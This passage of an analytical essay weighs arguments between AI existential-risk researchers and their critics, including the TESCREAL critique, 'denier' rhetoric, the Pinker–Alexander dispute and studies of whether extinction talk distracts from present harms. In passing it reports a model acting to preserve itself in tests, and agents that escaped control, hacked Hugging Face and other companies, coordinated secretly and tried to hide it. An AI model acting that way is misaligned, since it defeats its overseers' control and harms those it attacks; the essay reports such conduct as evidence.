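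The tests do bear on a narrower dispute. Yann LeCun used to argue, in a passage Russell quotes, that AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied that a machine cannot achieve its goal, whatever that is, if somebody switches it off, an argument known as instrumental convergence. Anthropic had not set out to build in a wish to survive, but its model sometimes acted as though it had one. The model may have been imitating people in its training text rather than reasoning as Russell expected, but LeCun's argument fails in either case.

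Companies and outside testers have continued to publish such results in 2026, so critics can no longer fairly say that risk researchers have only thought experiments. Critics can still say that a contrived test shows what a model may do but not how often it will do it in use. No test so far has measured the probability of extinction or shown that people will get only one chance to make a superhuman AI safe, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Barnett and colleagues instead expect many intermediate stages at which people could notice and fix problems.

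### Peer review and a small circle

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study how societies assess technology, reviewed the published research on existential risk from AI. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 188 papers after removing duplicates, and kept 81 peer-reviewed ones that were mainly about the topic. They found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and a habit of describing AI as if it were a person. One writer stipulated that an AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality".

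This is a serious criticism of those papers, but the sample leaves out much of what risk researchers rely on. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They chose peer-reviewed work because they expected stricter standards there, but they still found weak arguments, so peer review alone would not fix the problem. Their search ended before the tests of 2025, and it would have missed an experiment on how a model deceives its users unless the paper mentioned existential risk or something similar.

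The charge of narrow membership is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Shazeda Ahmed and other colleagues at Princeton, who found that producing knowledge and building a community are closely linked in AI safety. People who share funders, friends and reading lists can easily mistake agreement among themselves for confirmation. The remedy is to ask outsiders, and AI Impacts' surveys show that people outside the community also worry about AI risk.

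Other critics attack the researchers personally. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, an overview of speculation about AI, the artist and scholar Grba (2025) reasonably questions whether Bostrom ever explained how a superintelligence would arise. But Grba also sees "intellectual charlatanism" in such speculation and calls the psychological maturity of computer scientists "chronically iffy".

### Prophecy and tribulation

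Accelerationists and popular commentators often compare concern about AI risk to religion, and some academics do too. Ruby Thelot, writing for the Social Science Research Council in 2026, divides stories of AI doom into the stages of a religious apocalypse. A prophet warns of a coming disaster, a time of trials follows, humanity's survival is in doubt, and a higher power may intervene.

Warnings about AI do resemble Christian predictions of apocalypse, but the resemblance shows little about whether the warnings are true. Sagan's account of nuclear winter also had a prophet, a time of trials and a threat to humanity, and scientists still had to work out how much soot a burning city would send into the stratosphere. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, accepts that AI may be a risk but argues that predictions of an AI apocalypse deserve less trust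 because they parallel Christian ones, which it says warnings about climate change do not. But a critic could fit climate change into Thelot's stages too. Climate scientists are more credible because of their measurements, and a critic who compares the evidence for the two dangers doesn't need the comparison with Christianity.

Barnett and colleagues use the word "theology" more precisely, to mean that Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist, explain their ideas through parables, and allow no outcome between perfect success and extinction. They add that it would be unfair to dismiss the two simply by calling them religious leaders. This is the same complaint about untestable claims, and the word "theology" mostly makes it more insulting.

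*Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, by Internet of Bugs, compares the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, to people who keep postponing the end of the world. The forecasters have moved their expected dates back. That may be a proper response to evidence, so the useful test is whether they gave reasons for the new dates and have said what would change their underlying belief. Calling a group a cult should also rest on something checkable, such as whether it punishes members who dissent. A cult would not usually publish a post likening its members' fears to Christian apocalypticism, as this community has.

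### The TESCREAL argument

AI ethics researchers usually attack AI risk researchers' ideology. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the fullest version of this criticism in a 2024 paper, which *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and Gebru and Torres think the other six are closely related to that project.

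Gebru and Torres begin with the history of eugenics. The first wave started with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, and its supporters tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Its supporters deny any link with the earlier prejudice, but Gebru and Torres doubt this. They argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and that the seven movements share this ancestry, many members, and a belief that advanced AI will bring either paradise or doom. They also trace the movements' preoccupation with IQ to the first eugenicists, and quote leading figures as evidence that discriminatory attitudes persist.

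Billionaires sympathetic to these movements have put tens of billions of dollars into them. Gebru and Torres argue that this has motivated much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual task, even though many people working on AGI do not share the movements' beliefs. They say companies can then call themselves safety organisations while releasing harmful products. Torres makes a similar point in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which traces AI's boosters and its doomers to the same origins.

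In the last part of the paper, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined purpose, but that nobody can write adequate tests for one that is supposed to do everything. They conclude that AGI is inherently unsafe and that researchers should build systems with a limited, well-defined scope. This engineering argument is worth considering independently of the paper's claims about eugenics. Many AI risk researchers would accept much of it, because they also say that nobody knows how to verify that a general system is safe.

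### What an idea's origins can show

Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and his follower Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, developed it. Researchers who measure racial bias in software routinely use Galton and Pearson's methods. The methods work regardless of why Galton wanted them, so a bad origin doesn't make an idea false.

An idea's history matters more when people have no other reason to believe it. If everyone who feared AI had learned the fear from transhumanists, and would have learned it whether or not AI was dangerous, their agreement would be weak evidence. But Russell points out that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, worried about machines more intelligent than people decades before effective altruism or longtermism existed. Tests on AI models can also support or weaken the case for that fear, regardless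 of who pays for them or what the testers believe. So the fear's history is a reason to look for independent evidence, and these early concerns and tests provide some.

The TESCREAL label also covers people who disagree about AI risk, though it is supposed to explain their views on it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. Jaiswal's list of influential sympathisers includes Jaan Tallinn, who has funded work on AI risk for years, and Andreessen, who considers such work the product of a cult. A shared love of technology may explain why both think AI will be enormously powerful, but it can't explain why only Tallinn is afraid of it. Bareis and colleagues, who draw on the TESCREAL paper, even write that Andreessen's ties to the US vice president helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, though Andreessen had ridiculed the idea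 of such a risk in print.

Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, goes further than Gebru and Torres, calling the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and claiming that its leaders switched from promoting technology to warning about it as part of a strategy. This claim needs evidence of what the leaders planned, because the overlapping membership and borrowed ideas could also exist if they had sincerely become worried.

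The ideology can still affect which futures people count as disasters. Grba points to a 2002 essay in which Bostrom defined existential risk to include any permanent failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond the Earth. By that definition, a peaceful and sustainable society that stopped inventing things would belong in the same category as nuclear annihilation. Most people would probably reject that, and a legislator should ask which definition a witness is using. The 2023 statement is about extinction, which people can want to prevent without being transhumanists.

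## How do AI risk researchers discredit their critics?

Some AI risk researchers respond to being called a cult by calling their critics "deniers". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, began writing about "AI risk deniers" in 2015. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of insults that critics had used against his field, including "crypto-religious", "AI weenies" and "mental masturbation". Yampolskiy borrows the language used about climate change denial to define AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He wants people to call it out, as they do denial in history, healthcare and biology.

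### Tobacco, climate and AI

Calling critics deniers makes sense only if there is a consensus for them to deny. Yampolskiy's evidence for one is new research centres, industry coalitions and open letters signed by "thousands of leading practitioners". These show that many people want AI to be safe, which doesn't mean they expect a superintelligent machine to be catastrophic. Yampolskiy himself quotes a 2009 AAAI panel whose members doubted that computers would design ever more intelligent successors, or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. Later surveys also found that AI researchers disagreed widely about the risk. Yampolskiy also refers to the consensus "of the AI Safety community", but people tend to join that community because they already think the danger is serious, so their agreement is weak evidence of a wider consensus.

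Yampolskiy reserves "denialism" for people who reject the risks of AI systems that are already in use or soon will be. He considers "skepticism" a fairer word for doubts about superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that does not exist. But he also counts people who accept the risk and fail to act on it as implicit deniers, a category that could include almost anyone.

From the 1950s, cigarette makers promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to delay regulation. In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether anyone might use doubt about superintelligence in the same way, to keep regulators away from AI companies or to protect research funding. His second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), considers how to stop people spreading false statements on the subject. Baum found "only hints" of such behaviour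 by AI companies at the time, so his proposals were largely precautions.

Baum wanted to prevent false statements because corrections work poorly. In one kind of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there had been none. They accepted the correction but still named the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story. Baum suggested penalizing people who make false statements. When prominent people will not change their minds, he wrote, "they can at least be punished for getting it wrong". He cited a study in which researchers warned randomly chosen American state legislators that a fact-checker might expose their false statements, and those legislators then made fewer of them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of Baum's paper also lists legal requirements, modeled on *United States v. Philip Morris*, a court case against the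 tobacco industry.

Baum proposed a slogan about one critic, "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who wrote *Enlightenment Now* (2018), had written that as far as he knew there were no projects to build AGI, and that the concept was "barely coherent". Baum was right that such projects existed, since a survey had found 45 and Harvard itself had one. His evidence that the concept was coherent was weaker, because he cited AGI's journal and professional society, and phrenology had both of those too.

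A threat of exposure makes sense when a fact-checker can look up the answer, but much of the dispute over AI can't be settled that way. Baum asked for extra caution with open questions, yet he also applied the word "misinformation" to whichever view of them proves wrong. Bostrom fears that a dangerous AI would pass its safety tests by deceiving the testers, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects it to reveal that it is dangerous before it is capable of deceiving anyone. Baum wrote that only one of them could be right about a given system and that the other view "would qualify as misinformation". By that standard, any scientist who backs a reasonable hypothesis that later fails has spread misinformation.

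Events in 2026 made "denier" a fairer word for some critics. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in The Nation, describes alarming incidents from that summer. In late July, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face's website. Outside researchers later found that about 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents had planned the attack on secret message boards they had built, and had tried to cover it up. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had hacked other companies.

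Anyone who still says that AI agents cannot escape their developers' control is denying a documented fact, but it has not been established that AI will kill everyone. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Another expert could reject that judgement without disputing anything in the 91-page report on the attack.

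The label is especially inaccurate for Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction within five years, a possibility Jacob Coxon had raised on television after resigning from Anthropic. But Marcus also wrote that AI was already doing harm and posed many real risks. He defended Coxon against people who had lied about the length of Coxon's employment and called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus accepts the evidence of present danger but disputes a forecast, which is ordinary scientific disagreement.

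The tobacco comparison also fits the AI industry poorly. Cigarette companies told the public that their product was safe, whereas the heads of several leading AI companies have signed a warning that theirs might cause human extinction. Other people in the industry may still be promoting attacks on those who give such warnings, as *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues.

### Non-experts and wrong experts

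Yampolskiy also discounts some critics as "Non-Experts", such as psychologists and web developers, and others as "Wrong Experts", because most AI researchers do not study safety. He compares the second group to someone who knows all about cement but may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. Excluding both groups leaves only AI safety researchers to judge AI safety research. Yet he counts AI practitioners' signatures on open letters as evidence of a consensus. His objection to psychologists would also be a reason to discount Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known writers on AI risk.

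Another of Yampolskiy's categories is "Professional Skeptics", who he thinks are predisposed to question everything. His example is Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society. Shermer had argued that every doomsday scenario needs a long chain of events and fails if any one doesn't happen. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

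Yampolskiy could have replied well with a claim he makes elsewhere in the paper, that there are endless routes to a dangerous AI. With five independent routes, each as likely as Shermer's chain, the chance that at least one ends in disaster would be about 43%. Real routes are unlikely to be independent, since one good safeguard could block several. The disagreement is therefore about how many routes there are and what could block them, and Shermer's profession is irrelevant to it.

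The charge of ignorance is stronger when a critic has made predictions that failed. Alexander (2026) lists several of Pinker's in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. By Alexander's account, Pinker has doubted since 2019, when GPT-2 was released, that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 the two debated questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to avoid such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question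 about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander opposes the sceptics and chose the examples. A person can also doubt that improvement will be exponential and still expect some improvement. But Pinker was wrong about the trophies, and such failures are a good reason to discount a sceptic's views on what the next models won't be able to do.

They are a much weaker reason to discount what sceptics say about danger. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, breaks the case for existential risk into separate claims: that people can build a machine vastly better than humans at the mental skills needed to take over the world, that they can do it fairly soon, and that the machine may put its goals ahead of human welfare unless people take care over what those goals are. Progress since 2022 supports the first two claims, but it doesn't show what goals such a machine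 would have. Pinker also questions whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, one of the topics of Shermer's podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), and AI's improvement at arithmetic doesn't answer that question.

Suppose that in 2020 a sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would far surpass people by 2040, and a 1% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it did. The sceptic's overall estimate of the risk was then 0.2%. If the same person now considers such AI certain, the estimate rises to 1%, five times higher but still far below Alexander's estimate of at least 20%. They mostly still disagree about what very capable AI would do, and the attack on Hugging Face is better evidence about that than any arithmetic test.

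### Ranking the harms

Risk researchers' disputes with AI ethics researchers are more often about priorities. In 2023 Hinton said that the possibility of much smarter digital intelligence replacing people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", which are among the harms Gebru studies. He added that these harms "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He was comparing dangers without attacking anyone's right to be heard.

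Extinction would be worse than a biased hiring program, but to decide which deserves more effort, people also need to know how likely extinction is and whether the effort would do any good. AI ethics researchers dispute both points, so ranking extinction first will not persuade them.

In the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, concluded that calls for the other side to step back come "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp", with only an occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky in the other direction. He had expected the two camps to accuse each other about equally. He bases this conclusion on his reading and on conversations with colleagues, and says his own heart is mostly in AI safety.

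But people can belittle a field without telling its members to be quiet. Yampolskiy lists concern with short-term harms among the objections to AI risk, alongside the claim that superintelligence is impossible, so his list makes a researcher who prioritises biased policing look like a kind of sceptic. He also quotes Russell, who calls it "deflection" to argue that "there are more important things to focus on than the end of civilization". Few AI ethics researchers would accept that description, because they do not think AI is about to end civilisation. Yampolskiy does count discrimination and loss of privacy as AI risks, though, and he applies his harshest label only to people who deny such risks.

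Häggström infers that AI ethics researchers have no strong arguments for considering existential risk negligible, and he looks for psychological reasons why they persist in that view. He writes that they rarely say why they think so, and that when they do, their counterarguments "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". He gives his own debate with one of them, Virginia Dignum, as a typical example.

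This is asymmetric explanation, though Häggström labels it speculation. As with the biochemist Roberts, the explanation holds only if the verdict on the arguments is right. A simpler possibility is that AI ethics researchers put little work into rebuttals because they think the people predicting a catastrophe have to prove their case.

### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Alexander posted on X challenging Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous," he wrote. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He argued that debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward put-downs, and that people should bet on predictions they can verify rather than on who persuades an audience. He also apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity.

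In his reply of 6 October, Alexander accepted that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but wrote, "I didn't propose a debate in order to seek truth." He called Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable", joked that California law prevented him from proposing a duel, and said it would be satisfying to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watch him squirm. Alexander was openly attacking Pinker's standing, and his attack resembled the reputational punishment that Seth Baum had suggested for Pinker eight years earlier.

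Alexander had once advised people to do the opposite. He told readers who had lost respect for Steven Pinker because of his remarks about AI to treat him as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and to evaluate the ideas. The passage is reproduced on *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations.

Alexander accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that people fear AI only because they are male, and that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles". If Pinker did this, he was helping to discredit people instead of answering them, and Alexander was entitled to object. Pinker replied that he had never criticised Alexander or called him names, and that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". That is a good principle but only a partial answer, because Alexander had complained about the treatment of a whole group. Pinker also stood by calling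 most doomer scenarios "preposterous", which criticises an idea rather than a person but gives no reason to reject it.

Both men also made real arguments. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single scale of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that mental abilities tend to be correlated. Psychologists have found this in humans and rats, and a similar pattern across species. Newer AI models are also better than older ones at translating, writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in each skill.

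The comparison between old and new models is weaker than it looks, because any two abilities that improve over the same years will appear linked, as a child's height and vocabulary do. Still, Pinker has to explain why the same general methods have improved so many different skills. His point about experiments holds whether or not he can. A machine that reasoned better than any scientist would still have to wait for results, and we can't tell from either man's general view of intelligence how much that would slow it down.

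Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens by quoting an ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones on the survivors. The heading is "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had wanted to taunt him with on stage. The scenario does sound far-fetched, but that isn't evidence against it. Pinker's better point is that 2027, the year the forecasters had considered most likely, was about six weeks away. He fairly adds that their median dates were somewhat later.

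*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker calling Alexander's odds of extinction "moods with decimal points". The jibe makes the same objection as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on unreliable probabilities. Robbins, who parodies the novelist Ayn Rand, also points out that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. A reader could easily miss this agreement among the talk of duels and honour.

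### "Not a safe AI company"

AI risk researchers also discredit people who share their fears. Anthropic employs some of these people, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there and, Futrelle reports, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

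On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The head of Anthropic had signed the center's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the main complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

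In Gieryn's terms this is monopolization, because the organisers want to deny Anthropic the name of a safety-minded company. But they base their case on the company's conduct, which outsiders can check, rather than on its employees' psychology or beliefs. Anthropic's defenders could answer that a company may refuse to pause alone and still want everyone to pause together. Alexander noted in October that AI companies' warnings had begun to include calls for a coordinated slowdown. This defence is a reasonable answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it is less reassuring about safety, since the race continues until the other companies agree.

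The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included Tegmark, Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Someone can sign such a statement because they think Anthropic is endangering everyone, or because they think it exaggerates the danger and doesn't act on its own warnings, so the signatures cannot show that the signers agree about extinction. The charge of hypocrisy also has no bearing on whether Anthropic's warnings are true.

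## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction claim is that people give less attention to the harms AI does now than they would have if nobody had talked about extinction. AI ethics researchers can make this claim without showing that risk researchers are dishonest or that extinction is unlikely, because even a sincere and correct warning can do harm if it makes people neglect something else. "Attention" could mean public concern, media coverage, research money or lawmakers' time, and talk of extinction might reduce one of these without affecting the others.

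Critics often add that companies talk about extinction in order to distract people, but showing this would require evidence of what the companies intended. Critics also assume that any shift of attention would be a mistake, but that depends on how likely extinction is. Talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms even if no company intended it to and the shift was justified.

### The case for distraction

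The best-known version of this argument is a June 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The journal's editors argued that the prospect of an all-powerful AI makes nations compete to develop it, which encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry. They also thought it let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The philosopher Huw Price objected that the editorial attacked scientists' motives by comparing their warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to keep studying extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so has no drawbacks.

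*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains more fully how distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so their attention converges on the same issues. The four writers concede that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, and they want some research on extinction to continue. They object to making extinction risk a global priority, as the 2023 extinction statement asked. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so the distraction claim has a supporter inside one of the companies that supposedly benefit from it.

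*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024) argues that existential risk makes such good headlines that it diverts attention from immediate threats. It lists biased algorithms, false output, lost creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy, and recommends a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside these. But it does not measure any diversion. It cites a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists in which 58% said AI tools could entrench bias or discrimination, which, if anything, suggests that scientists kept worrying about present harms in a year full of talk about extinction.

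Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the claim as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and advocate self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
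- Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the growth in funding and the fear of extinction. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, and they usually play down risks. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

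Risto Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, organised the pause letter, which is a reason to check whether the reconstruction is fair. It leaves out the strongest version of the claim. Richards and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on any of the four effects, because if lawmakers' time is limited, discussing extinction can use some of it even if no company gains. Newsom's deepfake bills show that talk of extinction didn't take all of California lawmakers' attention, but it may still have taken some.

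### Public concern

The best test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between the groups that read them.

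Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, their ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time.

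| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale, Study 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 scale, Study 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale, Study 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale, Study 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale, Study 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale, Study 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
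| Impact, 1–10 scale, Study 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.)

Only one of the seven results suggests that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower. That drop is larger than any of the rises, but Study 3 did not reproduce it. The figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small drop but not with one as large as in Study 2.

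These experiments refute the idea that reading about extinction makes people immediately stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about slower effects. Participants answered straight after reading, and the control group had already lived through a year of headlines about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more. People can also rate every risk highly on a scale, whereas someone with a budget has to choose among them. The article's title is more definite than Hoes's statement in a University of Zurich press release that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

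A later study suggests that extinction may not hold people's attention well enough to distract them much from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They work for campaigning and policy groups that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for effective messages and had no obvious reason to defend either camp.

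Experts' concern isn't concentrated on a single risk either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 Delphi study, asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power and by disinformation.

### Media coverage

Existential risk did not dominate news coverage of AI's harms, although Nature's editors wrote that doomsday talk was "dominating debates about AI". *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that described negative effects of AI, from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as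 discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% covered existential risk, and 1.9% covered environmental damage.

These figures are approximate. The researchers could not collect most paywalled articles, and the language model they used to sort the rest put about 15% of a checked sample into plainly wrong categories. An average over nearly three years also doesn't show what happened in May and June 2023, and a count of articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20.

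Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk most often (9.1%) and environmental risk least (0.7%). This fits the distraction argument, but these outlets may have had little interest in the environment to begin with. In the same team's six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), right-leaning American outlets stressed extinction when writing about the safety of AI systems. They also covered discrimination and toxic content more than left-leaning outlets did (36.1% of articles against 24.9%), though some of that coverage consisted of complaints about bias against conservatives.

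Studies of change over time support the same conclusion. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT appeared. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased most, and those about long-term risks increased only modestly. So coverage of present harms grew while people were talking about extinction, though nobody can observe how much it would have grown without that talk.

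An analysis posted on a forum for effective altruists in late 2023 tried to estimate from Google searches whether interest in existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Its author works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the risk researchers than to the ethics researchers. The author modelled how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms, after allowing for interest in AI generally. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten of them. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

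The author assumes that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, but concedes that this is false and that the evidence is weak. For example, a big news story about a company could lead people to search for both. Swoboda and colleagues cite this analysis repeatedly, so their conclusion isn't independent support for it.

Talk of extinction did not dominate the news, and there is no good evidence that it reduced coverage of present harms, though a moderate reduction would be hard to detect with any of these methods.

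### Research money

There is less evidence about funding. The forum analysis covered grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large funders of AI ethics groups. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Ford also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three.

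These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding for those two groups. They don't rule out a slower effect, because foundations take months to decide on grants and longer to change their priorities. Less well-known organisations may also be struggling while these two do well. Money spent on extinction risk is a loss to AI ethics only if the funder would otherwise have spent it there. A donor who moved from malaria nets to AI risk, for example, took nothing from research on biased software. Nobody has established what the donors would have done instead, so this part of the claim is untested.

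### Lawmakers' time

The clearest case of extinction taking precedence is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with matters related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms. Even in this case, it is unclear what the summit displaced, because without the fear of catastrophe the government might have held no summit at all, rather than one about bias.

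American state lawmakers seem to have paid more attention to AI's benefits than to its dangers of any kind. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports from the 18 state AI committees that had published any, and found that they discussed benefits more than risks across economic sectors. Their discussions of risk were mostly brief and vague, and only partly matched the risks that researchers have identified. If anything distracted the committees from present harms, it was probably the hope of AI's benefits.

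Congress had other concerns too. An analyst who had testified at three hearings wrote in R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that the race with China had become the dominant concern about AI there. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members raised fears of destruction, but they also asked about pornographic deepfakes and federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, according to a news report posted by Rep. Min's office.

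Nature's complaint about executives has better support. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. But two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present harms, and industry witnesses are common at technology hearings whether or not extinction comes up.

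Counting hearings and reports can't show what lawmakers would have done without the extinction debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the matter as open. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't answer questions about institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention. To answer those, someone would have to follow particular bills or budget lines and show that officials dropped one proposal to make room for another.

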